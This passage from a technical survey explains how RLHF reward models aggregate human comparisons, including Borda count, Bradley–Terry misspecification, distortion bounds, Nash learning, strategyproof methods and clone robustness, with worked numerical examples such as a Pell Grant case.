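A beats B 60% of the time and also beats C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. Counting each answer's tie with itself, the Borda counts are

- A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- C: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33

The reward model therefore ranks B first, even though A has more than twice B's expected utility and a majority of raters prefer A to each of the other answers. B ranks first only because raters choose it over C so often.

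Solving the equations in step 2, with C's score set to 0, gives scores of about 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B. These scores predict the following win rates:

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

Every prediction is off by 14 percentage points, but the errors cancel when added up for each answer. No scores could fit the observed rates exactly, because those rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time. Fitting the model to majority votes would have ranked A first, because A wins both of its comparisons.

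### When the ranking matches expected utility

Hidden context does not always distort the learned ranking. The effect of hidden context on an answer is the answer's utility under a particular z minus the answer's expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches expected utility if these effects are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution. The effects on two answers must also be able to fall close enough together that even a small advantage in expected utility changes some choices.

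To see why, suppose a has higher expected utility than b. Since the hidden context affects both in the same way on average, a does at least as well as b against any third answer, and it beats b more than half the time in direct comparisons. Every comparison in the Borda count therefore favours a or is neutral.

Noisy judgement can satisfy these conditions. Even if the errors are normal instead of Gumbel, the order of the scores is still correct, though the gaps are slightly off. Differences between raters usually violate the conditions. A rater who likes detail will like it in many answers, so the effects on those answers' utilities are not independent. The effects are also not identically distributed when one answer divides opinion and another leaves everyone indifferent. In the example above, the hidden context raises A's utility by 4 or lowers it by 6, but never changes C's.

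### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive an identity that makes the difference between the two rules easier to see:

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a, z))

Here F_z is the cumulative distribution of utilities for a rater with hidden context z. It converts an answer's utility into the share of answers in the set that this rater likes less, with ties counting half. The identity holds because that share is the chance that answer a beats an answer drawn at random for this rater, and averaging that chance over raters gives the Borda count.

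Expected utility averages the utilities, whereas Borda count first converts each one to a percentile. In the three-answer example, A is the favourite of the 60% group, so its percentile for them is 5/6. If A's utility for that group were 1,000, its expected utility would rise from 6 to 600, but its percentile for them would still be 5/6.

If a rater's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the conversion from utility to percentile follows an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Moving from average to one standard deviation above average adds about 34 percentile points, but moving from two standard deviations to three adds only about 2. The reward model therefore gives little weight to the difference between a very good answer and an exceptional one.

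Such an omission can matter a great deal to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using customers' judgements of how helpful its answers are. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Low-income students then miss advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

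Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But the answer with the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower by ln 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.1, policy training then divides its odds relative to the other answer by 4¹⁰, or roughly a million. If the grant were worth only 2 units to low-income students, leaving it out would be better on average, yet the raters would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone are not, in general, enough to determine which answer has the higher expected utility.

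### Answers that nobody loves

Borda count can also reward an answer that is nobody's strong favourite. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion" and illustrate it with summaries of three lengths, judged by three equally large groups of readers:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
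| Expected utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest expected utility but the highest Borda count. It tends to beat the long summary among readers who like short summaries, and the short summary among readers who like long ones. It tends to beat both among readers who slightly prefer medium ones.

The size of the effect depends on how consistently raters choose the summary they prefer. Shirali and colleagues assume that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities. Under that assumption, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, because readers with strong preferences hardly ever choose it over their favourite. Its score is 0.013 higher than theirs, and with β = 0.1 its odds against either rival rise by 14%. If raters always chose the summary they preferred, the medium summary would win two-thirds of those comparisons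 and its odds would rise by a factor of 1,024. Training on expected utility would instead have favoured the long summary, multiplying its odds over the medium one by 28.

In both versions of the example, one set of scores reproduces all the win rates exactly, so a developer who checked the reward model's predictions against raters' choices would find nothing wrong. The same is true of the Pell Grant example, because a single score gap can always match the win rate between two answers. Developers therefore can't rely on a poor fit, like the one in the example with A, B and C, to reveal that the ranking differs from expected utility.

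Shirali and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the responses to estimate utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although each group ranked it second or third. Expected utility was highest for the fourth option, "not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first. So the two rules can disagree on plausible preferences. The result is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the respondents were describing their own plans rather than judging answers, and the estimated utilities depend on an assumed model of choice.

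### Is Borda count a reasonable rule?

Percentiles have the advantage of giving every rater the same range of influence, from 0 to 1. Under expected utility, a few raters with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be quite dangerous. A chatbot that serves the public may do better with answers most people find acceptable.

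Halpern and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of consensus. Borda count tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to, even over an answer that a narrow majority prefers, and it ranks polarising answers lower. Critics say it favours bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. That seems to matter less for a summary that a mixed audience will read than for a poem.

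Others object that Borda count can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five rank blue first. The paper's alternative is a maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with the probabilities set so that no other choice beats the lottery on average in pairwise votes. If one answer beats every rival by majority vote, the lottery always picks it.

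The colour example is not decisive, because rankings do not show how strong people's preferences are. If the three people who chose blue like red almost as much, and the other two can't stand blue, then red is the better choice on average. A maximal lottery would also leave out the Pell Grant, since most customers prefer answers without it. The example with A, B and C is a stronger case against Borda count, because the option the majority prefers also has higher expected utility, but Borda count ranks it lower.

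Developers can aggregate RLHF data with rules other than Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a developer could learn the win rates and choose the voting rule afterwards. Copeland's rule, for example, can be computed from win rates alone. Among rules that award points by position on a ballot, however, win rates determine the result only for Borda count.

### Why raters may gain by misreporting

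Under Borda count, an answer's position depends on its results against every other answer. A rater can therefore lower the position of a rival to their favourite without lying about which of the two they prefer. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who prefer blue falsely say that green is better than red, but answer truthfully about blue. Red drops from 7 points to 5, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

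Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences in order to influence the reward model, though this doesn't show that raters do so. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider the problem less pressing for RLHF than for elections. A voter usually ranks a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a rater sees a small sample from an unlimited set of possible answers and can't easily predict how one choice will affect the scores of answers that nobody has compared. They also cite research on binary classifiers in which about 10% of raters had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. That is reassuring for a dataset with thousands of raters, but less so for InstructGPT, which had about 40 contractors, so 10% would have been four people.

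Replacing Borda count with an average of raters' utilities can make manipulation easier. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that estimates each rater's utilities separately and then looks for the policy with the highest average utility. Its example has two raters and two answers. Suppose the answers are scored for detail and warmth. One answer scores ½ for each, and the other scores ¾ for detail and 0 for warmth. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth.

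If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total utility of 1, against ¾ for the detailed answer. But if the rater who cares about detail also pretends to dislike warmth, that rater's reported utility for the balanced answer falls to 0, its reported total falls to ½, and the detailed answer wins. The dishonest rater's true utility rises from ½ to ¾, while the other rater's falls from ½ to 0.

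The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which all raters but one want the same answer. The remaining rater gains very slightly from a different answer, which also has a lot of a quality that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about that quality, this rater can change the outcome and destroy almost all of the group's utility. Borda count would limit such exaggeration because a rater can do no more for an answer than rank it first.

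### Methods that resist manipulation

A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. With three or more options, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can mean picking an answer that everyone else finds worthless, when another answer would have pleased all k people almost as much as their favourites. Restricting the choice to two options fails when both are bad. A similar theorem covers rules that use chance, and the 1/k limit applies to them too.

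Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by adding an assumption and accepting approximate strategyproofness. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's comparisons, which gives an estimate of how much that rater values each feature of an answer, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' values instead of the average.
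3. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Using the median discourages exaggeration. If a rater wants more warmth than the median rater, claiming to want vastly more doesn't move the median. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are imprecise, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater.

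The added assumption is that the policy can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This is a strong assumption for language, because more detail usually means more words. The method also assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires a record of who made each comparison.

A median can't protect a minority either. In the Pell Grant example, the median customer loses 1 unit when an answer mentions the grant, so the method would leave the grant out. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the policy approaches the best average utility as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But this result requires the median to approach the average, which will not happen if preferences are as lopsided as in this example.

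In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the problem of estimating preferences and study which ways of combining raters' reported utilities are strategyproof. They treat the system's use as a series of choices between two options and identify two families of strategyproof rules. The first decides each choice by a vote, counting only which option each rater's reported utilities favour, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. The second, random dictatorship, picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. A single model can reproduce random dictatorship's average effect on everyone's utility. Both kinds of rule choose the best outcome whenever all raters have identical preferences.

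On the Pell Grant question, a majority vote would again omit the information, while random dictatorship would include it a fifth of the time. Voting choice by choice is strategyproof partly because each vote has only two options, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three. A chatbot chooses among a huge number of possible answers, so it is unclear how well the result applies there.

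Developers could also pay raters in ways that reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to elicit honest opinions when nobody can check the right answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications. The Borda theorem would still apply if raters were paid for honesty, because every rater in the examples with A, B and C, the Pell Grant and the summaries is already honest.

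## Can more comparisons reveal what people want on average?

Extra comparisons make win rates more precise, but even a perfectly measured win rate can leave open which answer has the higher expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers and two imaginary populations. Everyone values answer A at 0, while raters disagree about answer B:

| | Half the raters value B at | The other half value B at | Expected utility of B |
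|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

On average, giving people answer B would benefit Population 1 and harm Population 2. But each rater picks the answer with the higher utility, so B wins exactly half of its comparisons in both populations. A learning method that receives only anonymous choices therefore gets the same data from both and must produce the same scores, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Even a billion more comparisons would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

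### Why random errors do not solve the problem

The raters in this proof never make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model they do, but they make fewer when their preference is stronger, so the error rate indicates how strong the preference is. If the raters above followed the model, B would win 61% of comparisons in Population 1 and 39% in Population 2, so the data would distinguish the two populations. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that enough repeated choices from one such rater would reveal all of that rater's utilities, up to an additive constant.

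Pooling choices from different raters loses much of this information. If d is how much more a rater values B than A, the difference in expected utility is the average of d over raters, but B's win rate is the average of σ(d). Because the logistic function σ is nonlinear, the win rate generally doesn't equal σ of the average d.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model still prefers the worse answer. Suppose 70% of raters value B at 1 and the other 30% value it at −3, with A again at 0. B's expected utility is −0.2, but its win rate is

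0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−3) = 52.6%

If everyone valued B at 0.10, the win rate would be the same, and 0.10 is the score the reward model learns. Now suppose the 30% lose 1,000 instead of 3. B's win rate falls only to 51.2%, because those raters already picked A 95% of the time. The reward model would still score B above A, however much B harmed them.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises with any curve that is not a straight line. If the chance of choosing B rose in proportion to d, the average win rate would give the average of d directly.

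Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average utility from anonymous comparisons. They also prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters does not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose half of the raters value three answers at 6, 3 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The best answer beats the middle one 73% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst equally often. If a single set of Bradley–Terry scores produced those two rates, the best answer would beat the worst 88% of the time, but it wins only 75%. The reward model is therefore misspecified, even though Bradley–Terry describes each rater perfectly.

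Noisier raters can even produce a better ranking. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two equally large groups and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Expected utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

When Bradley–Terry raters have a temperature of 1, DPO ranks Answer 1 above Answer 2. At a temperature of 2, it correctly ranks Answer 2 above Answer 1. At the lower temperature, Group 2's preference for Answer 2 over Answer 3 is strong enough to make its choices nearly certain, so the last few units of utility barely affect them. The added noise at the higher temperature puts those choices on a steeper part of the Bradley–Terry curve, where the same units have more effect.

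### When the majority gives the right order

An assumption about how raters differ can replace the missing information. Aouad and colleagues assume that utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every rater who values an answer more than average, another values it less than average by the same amount. Of two answers, the one most raters prefer then always has the higher average utility.

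To see why, suppose two answers have the same expected utility. For every rater with a gap of d, there is another with a gap of −d, and σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, so the win rate is exactly 50%. If one answer then improves equally for everyone, every rater becomes more likely to choose it, so its win rate rises above 50%.

Aouad and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss can misjudge the average even when utilities are symmetric, because it gives less weight to raters who choose confidently. In their analysis, each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the differences between compared answers are normally distributed. The reward model then learns an average of the raters' utilities, weighted by the average variance of each rater's choices. This variance is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.05 for a choice made with 95% confidence. Their alternative, the sign estimator,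 chooses scores whose order agrees with as many of the raters' choices as possible and ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

In tests on simulated personas calibrated to real users, without imposed symmetry, disagreement with the population's true average preferences was 12% for standard RLHF and 8% for the sign estimator. The estimator also did well against methods that track individual raters. These results are encouraging, but symmetry is a strong assumption in the cases that cause most concern. In the Pell Grant example, preferences are lopsided and the majority's choice is a poor guide to the average.

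### Is the average the right target?

Maximising expected utility is a decision about how to treat people who disagree. Shirali and colleagues defend it by arguing that Bradley–Terry choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding 5 to one group's utility for every answer would not change any choice. A rule for combining the groups' utilities should therefore rank the answers the same way before and after this change. Under mild regularity conditions, the only rule that always keeps the ranking the same is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, plus a constant.

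An example from Halpern and colleagues shows what goes wrong with other rules. Answer A gives everyone a utility of 2, while answer B gives half of the raters 3 and the other half 1, so the averages are equal. A rule based on the worst-off group's utility ranks A higher, by 2 to 1. So does Nash welfare, which multiplies the two groups' utilities, giving 4 for A and 3 for B. Adding 5 to both utilities of the group that dislikes B makes the lowest utility 2 under A and 3 under B, and the products 14 and 18, so both rules now rank B higher. Yet no rater would choose differently, and the averages are still equal.

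A critic could reject two of the argument's conditions. First, it considers only rules that score an answer using the groups' utilities for that answer alone, which excludes Borda count. Second, it treats the zero point of each group's utility as arbitrary. If everyone agreed that receiving no answer counted as zero, adding 5 to a group's utilities would change their meaning, and a developer could protect the worst-off group by learning how each group compares answers with that baseline.

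There is a moral case for a rule that prioritizes the worst-off, because an average can hide a serious loss to a few people behind small gains to many. Shirali and colleagues show that ordinary comparisons can't support such a rule, but not that the rule is unfair. A weighted sum can also give a minority some protection by giving its members more weight, though Shirali and colleagues think unequal weights would need a strong justification.

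Averaging utilities across raters also requires assuming that their choices are equally noisy, because the Bradley–Terry model measures each rater's utilities in units of that rater's noise. If a hurried rater's choices are twice as noisy as those of a careful rater with the same preferences, the hurried rater's estimated utilities will be half as large and count half as much in the average.

### How much utility can be lost

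Even if the best answer is impossible to identify, a method might still find one that is nearly as good. Gölz and colleagues measure how far a method falls short by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method delivers only half the best achievable average utility.

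Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities. A rater with utilities u₁ and u₂ for answers y₁ and y₂ picks y₁ with probability σ(λ(u₁ − u₂)), where λ sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the choice. (The paper calls this parameter β, which this report already uses for the penalty on drift.) If one answer has utility 1 and the other has utility 0, a rater with λ = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a rater with λ = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time.

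The table gives their results for unlimited data. "About" describes the behaviour when λ is large.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per rater | At least about λ/2 | At least about λ/2 |
| Nash learning | About λ/2 | About λ/2 |
| Standard RLHF and DPO | At least about λ, at most of order λ² | Can grow exponentially with λ, or without bound if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently |

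The exact lower bound is

(λ/2) · (1 + exp(−λ)) / (1 − exp(−λ))

This is 1.08 for λ = 1, 2.53 for λ = 5 and 5.00 for λ = 10. Random errors help here too. If raters never erred, the worst-case loss would grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers, while the bound for Bradley–Terry raters does not depend on that number.

A simple example shows why no method can do better. Suppose λ = 5 and there are 100 answers, one of which is special. For 19.9% of raters, the special answer is worth 1 and the others nothing. For everyone else, the special answer is worth nothing and the others are worth 0.1 each. All comparisons then split 50–50, so a method can only guess which answer is special, and it will nearly always guess wrong. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other answer, a ratio of about 2.5.

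Standard RLHF does much worse than this bound when drift is limited, but later work narrows the circumstances in which that happens. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential losses to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model tends to give. The paper shows that if the two distributions are the same and developers cap the learned scores, distortion is only of order λ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. If the distributions differ, the loss in a representative range of drift penalties grows roughly as λ times the size of the mismatch, measured by the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. The paper's lay summary concludes that differences in users' preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

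### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning skips the step of turning comparisons into a score for each answer. It builds on maximal lotteries, the voting rule that picks an answer at random with carefully set probabilities. Halpern and colleagues trace the rule to Germain Kreweras in 1965. It can be computed in three steps:

1. For each pair of answers, subtract the losing share from the winning share to get a margin. An answer that wins 60% of comparisons has a margin of 0.2 over its rival.
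2. Treat the margins as payoffs in a game. Two players each choose an answer, and the player whose answer raters prefer wins the margin from the other.
3. Find the probabilities that make a player's expected payoff at least zero against every choice the opponent could make. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such probabilities exist.

Suppose raters prefer the formatted sleep plan to the paragraph 70% of the time, the paragraph to the single sentence 60% of the time, and the sentence to the plan 60% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so every answer loses to one of the others. The margins are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The maximal lottery gives the plan and the paragraph a probability of 25% each and the sentence 50%. No answer beats this mixture on average. Against the plan, for example, the mixture's expected margin is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.

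Nash learning applies the same game to policies. Developers train a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which answer raters would prefer. They then train the policy against earlier versions of itself, which moves it towards a policy that no rival beats on average. As in RLHF, a penalty for drift keeps both policies close to the starting model.

The reason this achieves a distortion of about λ/2 is that a straight line can stand in for the logistic curve. For a rater who values two answers at u and v, the expected margin is 2σ(λ(u − v)) − 1. Write c for the margin of a perfect answer over a worthless one, which is 2σ(λ) − 1. On gaps from 0 to 1, the margin lies below the curve's tangent at zero, which has slope λ/2, and above the straight line that joins its endpoints, which has slope c. Together these facts give

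margin ≤ (λ/2) · u − c · v

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over raters gives average utilities. Let W be the average utility of the Nash policy and W* that of the best policy. Since no rival beats the Nash policy, its margin over the best policy is at least zero:

0 ≤ (λ/2) · W − c · W*

Therefore W*/W is at most λ/(2c), which equals the lower bound above. The same argument works with a limit on drift if the best policy is also subject to that limit.

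Nash learning would correct Borda count's choice in the earlier example with A, B and C, but it would still leave out the Pell Grant. It guarantees only that the population's average utility is within some factor of the best possible.

### Losses outside the worst case

The bounds describe worst-case populations. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers a rare measurement on human preferences, though only for coffee. People had rated four coffees, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They held back other ratings to measure how much utility each method delivered.

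Under Nash learning, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. A method that accounted for group membership reduced the distortion to 1.08. The group-aware method also did better in a smaller exploratory study, which used ratings that language models generated for six answers to one question.

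The group lost about 22% of the utility it could have had. This loss is far from exponential, and it falls on the worst-served group, which Nash learning is not guaranteed to protect. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a chatbot might give, and the simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry model by design. The result suggests moderate losses in an ordinary case, but provides little evidence about rare, high-stakes questions, where a few people may have far more to gain or lose than everyone else.

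### What richer feedback can reveal

Developers could ask for ratings instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to raters' utilities by least squares recovers expected utility, because the mean of a set of values is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. This requires raters to report utilities on a common scale. If one person's 8 out of 10 is another's 6, the average will mix differences in preference with differences in how people use numbers.

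Comparisons are more informative when the data records which ones came from the same rater. Suppose raters split 50–50 between a short and a long answer to a question about sleep, and split the same way on a question about tax. They may all be indifferent to length, or half may always prefer the short answer and half the long one. A rater's two choices will match on length half the time if everyone is indifferent, but every time if the raters are divided.

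Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, which would let a developer optimize for the average, for the worst-off or for any other target. The results they describe assume that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and they require further structural conditions. In the proof with Populations 1 and 2, extra comparisons from the same people would not help, because raters who always pick the one they prefer of two unrelated answers reveal only how they rank the answers, not how strongly they prefer one to another.

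The training method also has to use the information about which comparisons came from the same rater. Gölz and colleagues show that the λ/2 lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each rater provides several comparisons, since both methods pool them. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO for data in which each comparison is paired with another by the same rater. The pairs are needed because the leading error in ordinary DPO depends on how much utility gaps vary between raters, which can't be estimated from single choices.

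If every type of rater judges every pair, the average can be calculated exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers B to A are exp(d), where d is B's utility to that rater minus A's. Multiplying the odds for one rater of each type gives exp(sum of d), which is the probability that they all choose B divided by the probability that they all choose A. If the types are equally common, dividing the logarithm of this ratio by the number of types gives the difference in expected utility between B and A.

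Shirali and colleagues propose a loss for direct alignment that learns the right policy from such data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. If each of ten types is equally likely to prefer either response, all ten agree on about one pair in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss of this kind can learn the right policy and also use the remaining data. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding those pairs but requires more training and storage.

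Asking raters to choose the best of three answers can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. If half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when these raters pick their favourite, A and C each get half the votes and B gets none, whereas indifferent raters would give each answer a third. Halpern and colleagues cite a result that best-of-three choices identify preferences almost completely in a model with hidden utilities, again under structural conditions.

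The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong a preference is. Halpern and colleagues point to work that uses response times to recover information missing from the choice alone. To use response times, a developer needs a model of how they relate to strength of preference. Such a model seems harder to build for chatbot answers than for short video clips, because a rater may spend most of the time reading.

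Knowing which groups a rater belongs to helps in a different way, because the system can then give different people different answers. Brodkey and colleagues consider two equally common groups, where one values only the first of two answers and the other values only the second. Any policy that treats the groups alike delivers an average utility of ½, but a policy that uses each user's group can deliver 1. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students would prefer the answer with the grant in every comparison, so a system with access to users' incomes could mention the grant to those students and leave it out for others.

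Their method learns such a policy from one comparison per person and achieves the optimal bound of about λ/2 for every group at once, even when groups overlap. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Developers must name the groups in advance and know which groups each person belongs to, both in training and in use. The theory covers only a fixed prompt with a fixed list of answers, and the welfare guarantee assumes all raters have the same λ.

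The benefit depends on how well the groups predict preferences. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the bound for anonymous data.

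## How does the choice of answers to compare change the scores?

If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the choice of answers to compare would affect only the precision of the scores. Any set of comparisons that linked all the answers would eventually lead to the same scores, but a well-chosen set would need fewer comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this case with 100 items, each with one true value, and compared ways of estimating those values. Bradley–Terry fitting on random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform a tournament method that used fewer than 2,500, mostly between items that looked closely matched.

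When the model is false, the choice of answers also affects which scores fit best, even with unlimited data. Suppose answer c makes up a share D(c) of the answers drawn for comparison. Halpern and colleagues give the condition behind the Borda theorem in this more general form. For every answer a, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Σ D(c) · σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ D(c) · p(a, c)

As in the earlier version, the answer's predicted and observed win rates must agree on average, but that average is now weighted by each opponent's share of the answer's comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the true utilities reproduce every win rate, so they satisfy this condition whatever the shares are. If no scores can reproduce every win rate, the prediction errors can only cancel on average, and the shares determine how much each error counts.

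### A third answer that reverses the order of two others

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with the two equally large groups from the earlier temperature example, who value three answers at 6, 1 and 4 and at 3, 9 and 4. Answer 2 has the highest expected utility, 0.5 above Answer 1. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with personal utilities, the win rates are:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first answer |
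|---|---|
| Answer 1 over Answer 2 | 49.8% |
| Answer 1 over Answer 3 | 57.5% |
| Answer 2 over Answer 3 | 52.0% |

Answer 2 narrowly beats Answer 1 in direct comparisons, but Answer 1 does better against Answer 3, so which of the two scores higher depends on how often Answer 3 appears. If Answers 1 and 2 are equally common, Answer 2 scores higher when Answer 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the answers drawn, and Answer 1 scores higher when it makes up more. Collecting more data would not prevent this switch.

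The first two answers are almost tied at both 2% and 4%, with scores less than 0.005 apart, so the reversal itself would hardly affect the policy. The gap grows as Answer 3 becomes more common. When all three answers are equally common, Answer 1 leads by 0.067, and policy training with β = 0.1 nearly doubles the odds of Answer 1 over Answer 2. Training on expected utility would instead have multiplied the odds of Answer 2 over Answer 1 by 148.

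The third answer can change the order even if it is nobody's favourite. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, both groups value Answer 3 at 2 and the other utilities stay the same. Without Answer 3, Answer 2 ranks first. With all three equally common, Answer 1 has a Borda count of 0.62 and Answer 2 has 0.55, because Group 1 usually prefers Answer 3 to Answer 2. Social choice theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A defender of Borda count could argue that Answer 3 is relevant because comparisons with it give some evidence of how much raters like the other two, but in this example that evidence is misleading.

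In a less artificial case, the Pew survey on electric vehicles, Shirali and colleagues found that moving 20% of the comparison probability between options, starting from equal shares, was enough to change the Borda winner. They chose this question to illustrate the problem. In most of the survey questions they examined, Borda count and average utility gave the same ranking. One explanation they suggest is that political groups often answered in similar ways. They also searched for the smallest change in the shares that would reorder two options. This measures how fragile a ranking is, but not how much an ordinary dataset would change it.

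### Why paraphrases matter

Chatbot developers rarely set these shares deliberately. They sample answers from a language model, and Halpern and colleagues note that such models often produce the same few substantive answers in many wordings. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Each paraphrase counts as a separate answer, so the number of wordings of one answer affects the scores of the others.

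Consider again the crowd split 60/20/20 over the answers about sleep, where the plan beats the paragraph 80% of the time and the sentence 60%, and the paragraph beats the sentence 80%. Now suppose the language model produces the sentence in four wordings that raters like equally. The Borda counts change as follows:

| Answer | One wording of the sentence | Four wordings of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
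| Plan | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Paragraph | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sentence | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The paragraph now scores higher than the plan because raters choose it over the sentence more often than they choose the plan over the sentence, and the sentence now makes up two-thirds of the answers they are compared with. No rater has changed their mind, and most still prefer the plan to the paragraph.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer sufficiently similar to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as desired and gives the two similar answers nearly equal scores. They prove that minimizing the standard Bradley–Terry loss, even with a penalty for large scores, is not robust in this sense.

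### Giving duplicates less weight

Their remedy is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. An embedding, which is a list of numbers that describes a text, places each answer at a point in this space. The weight w(a) is the fraction of the space that lies closer to answer a than to any other answer in the comparison set. The weighted loss is

L = −Σ w(a) · w(b) · p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b))

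plus a similarly weighted penalty for large scores. The sum covers all ordered pairs of answers.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Answers at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third answer at (0.9, 1) gives these weights:

| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
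| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
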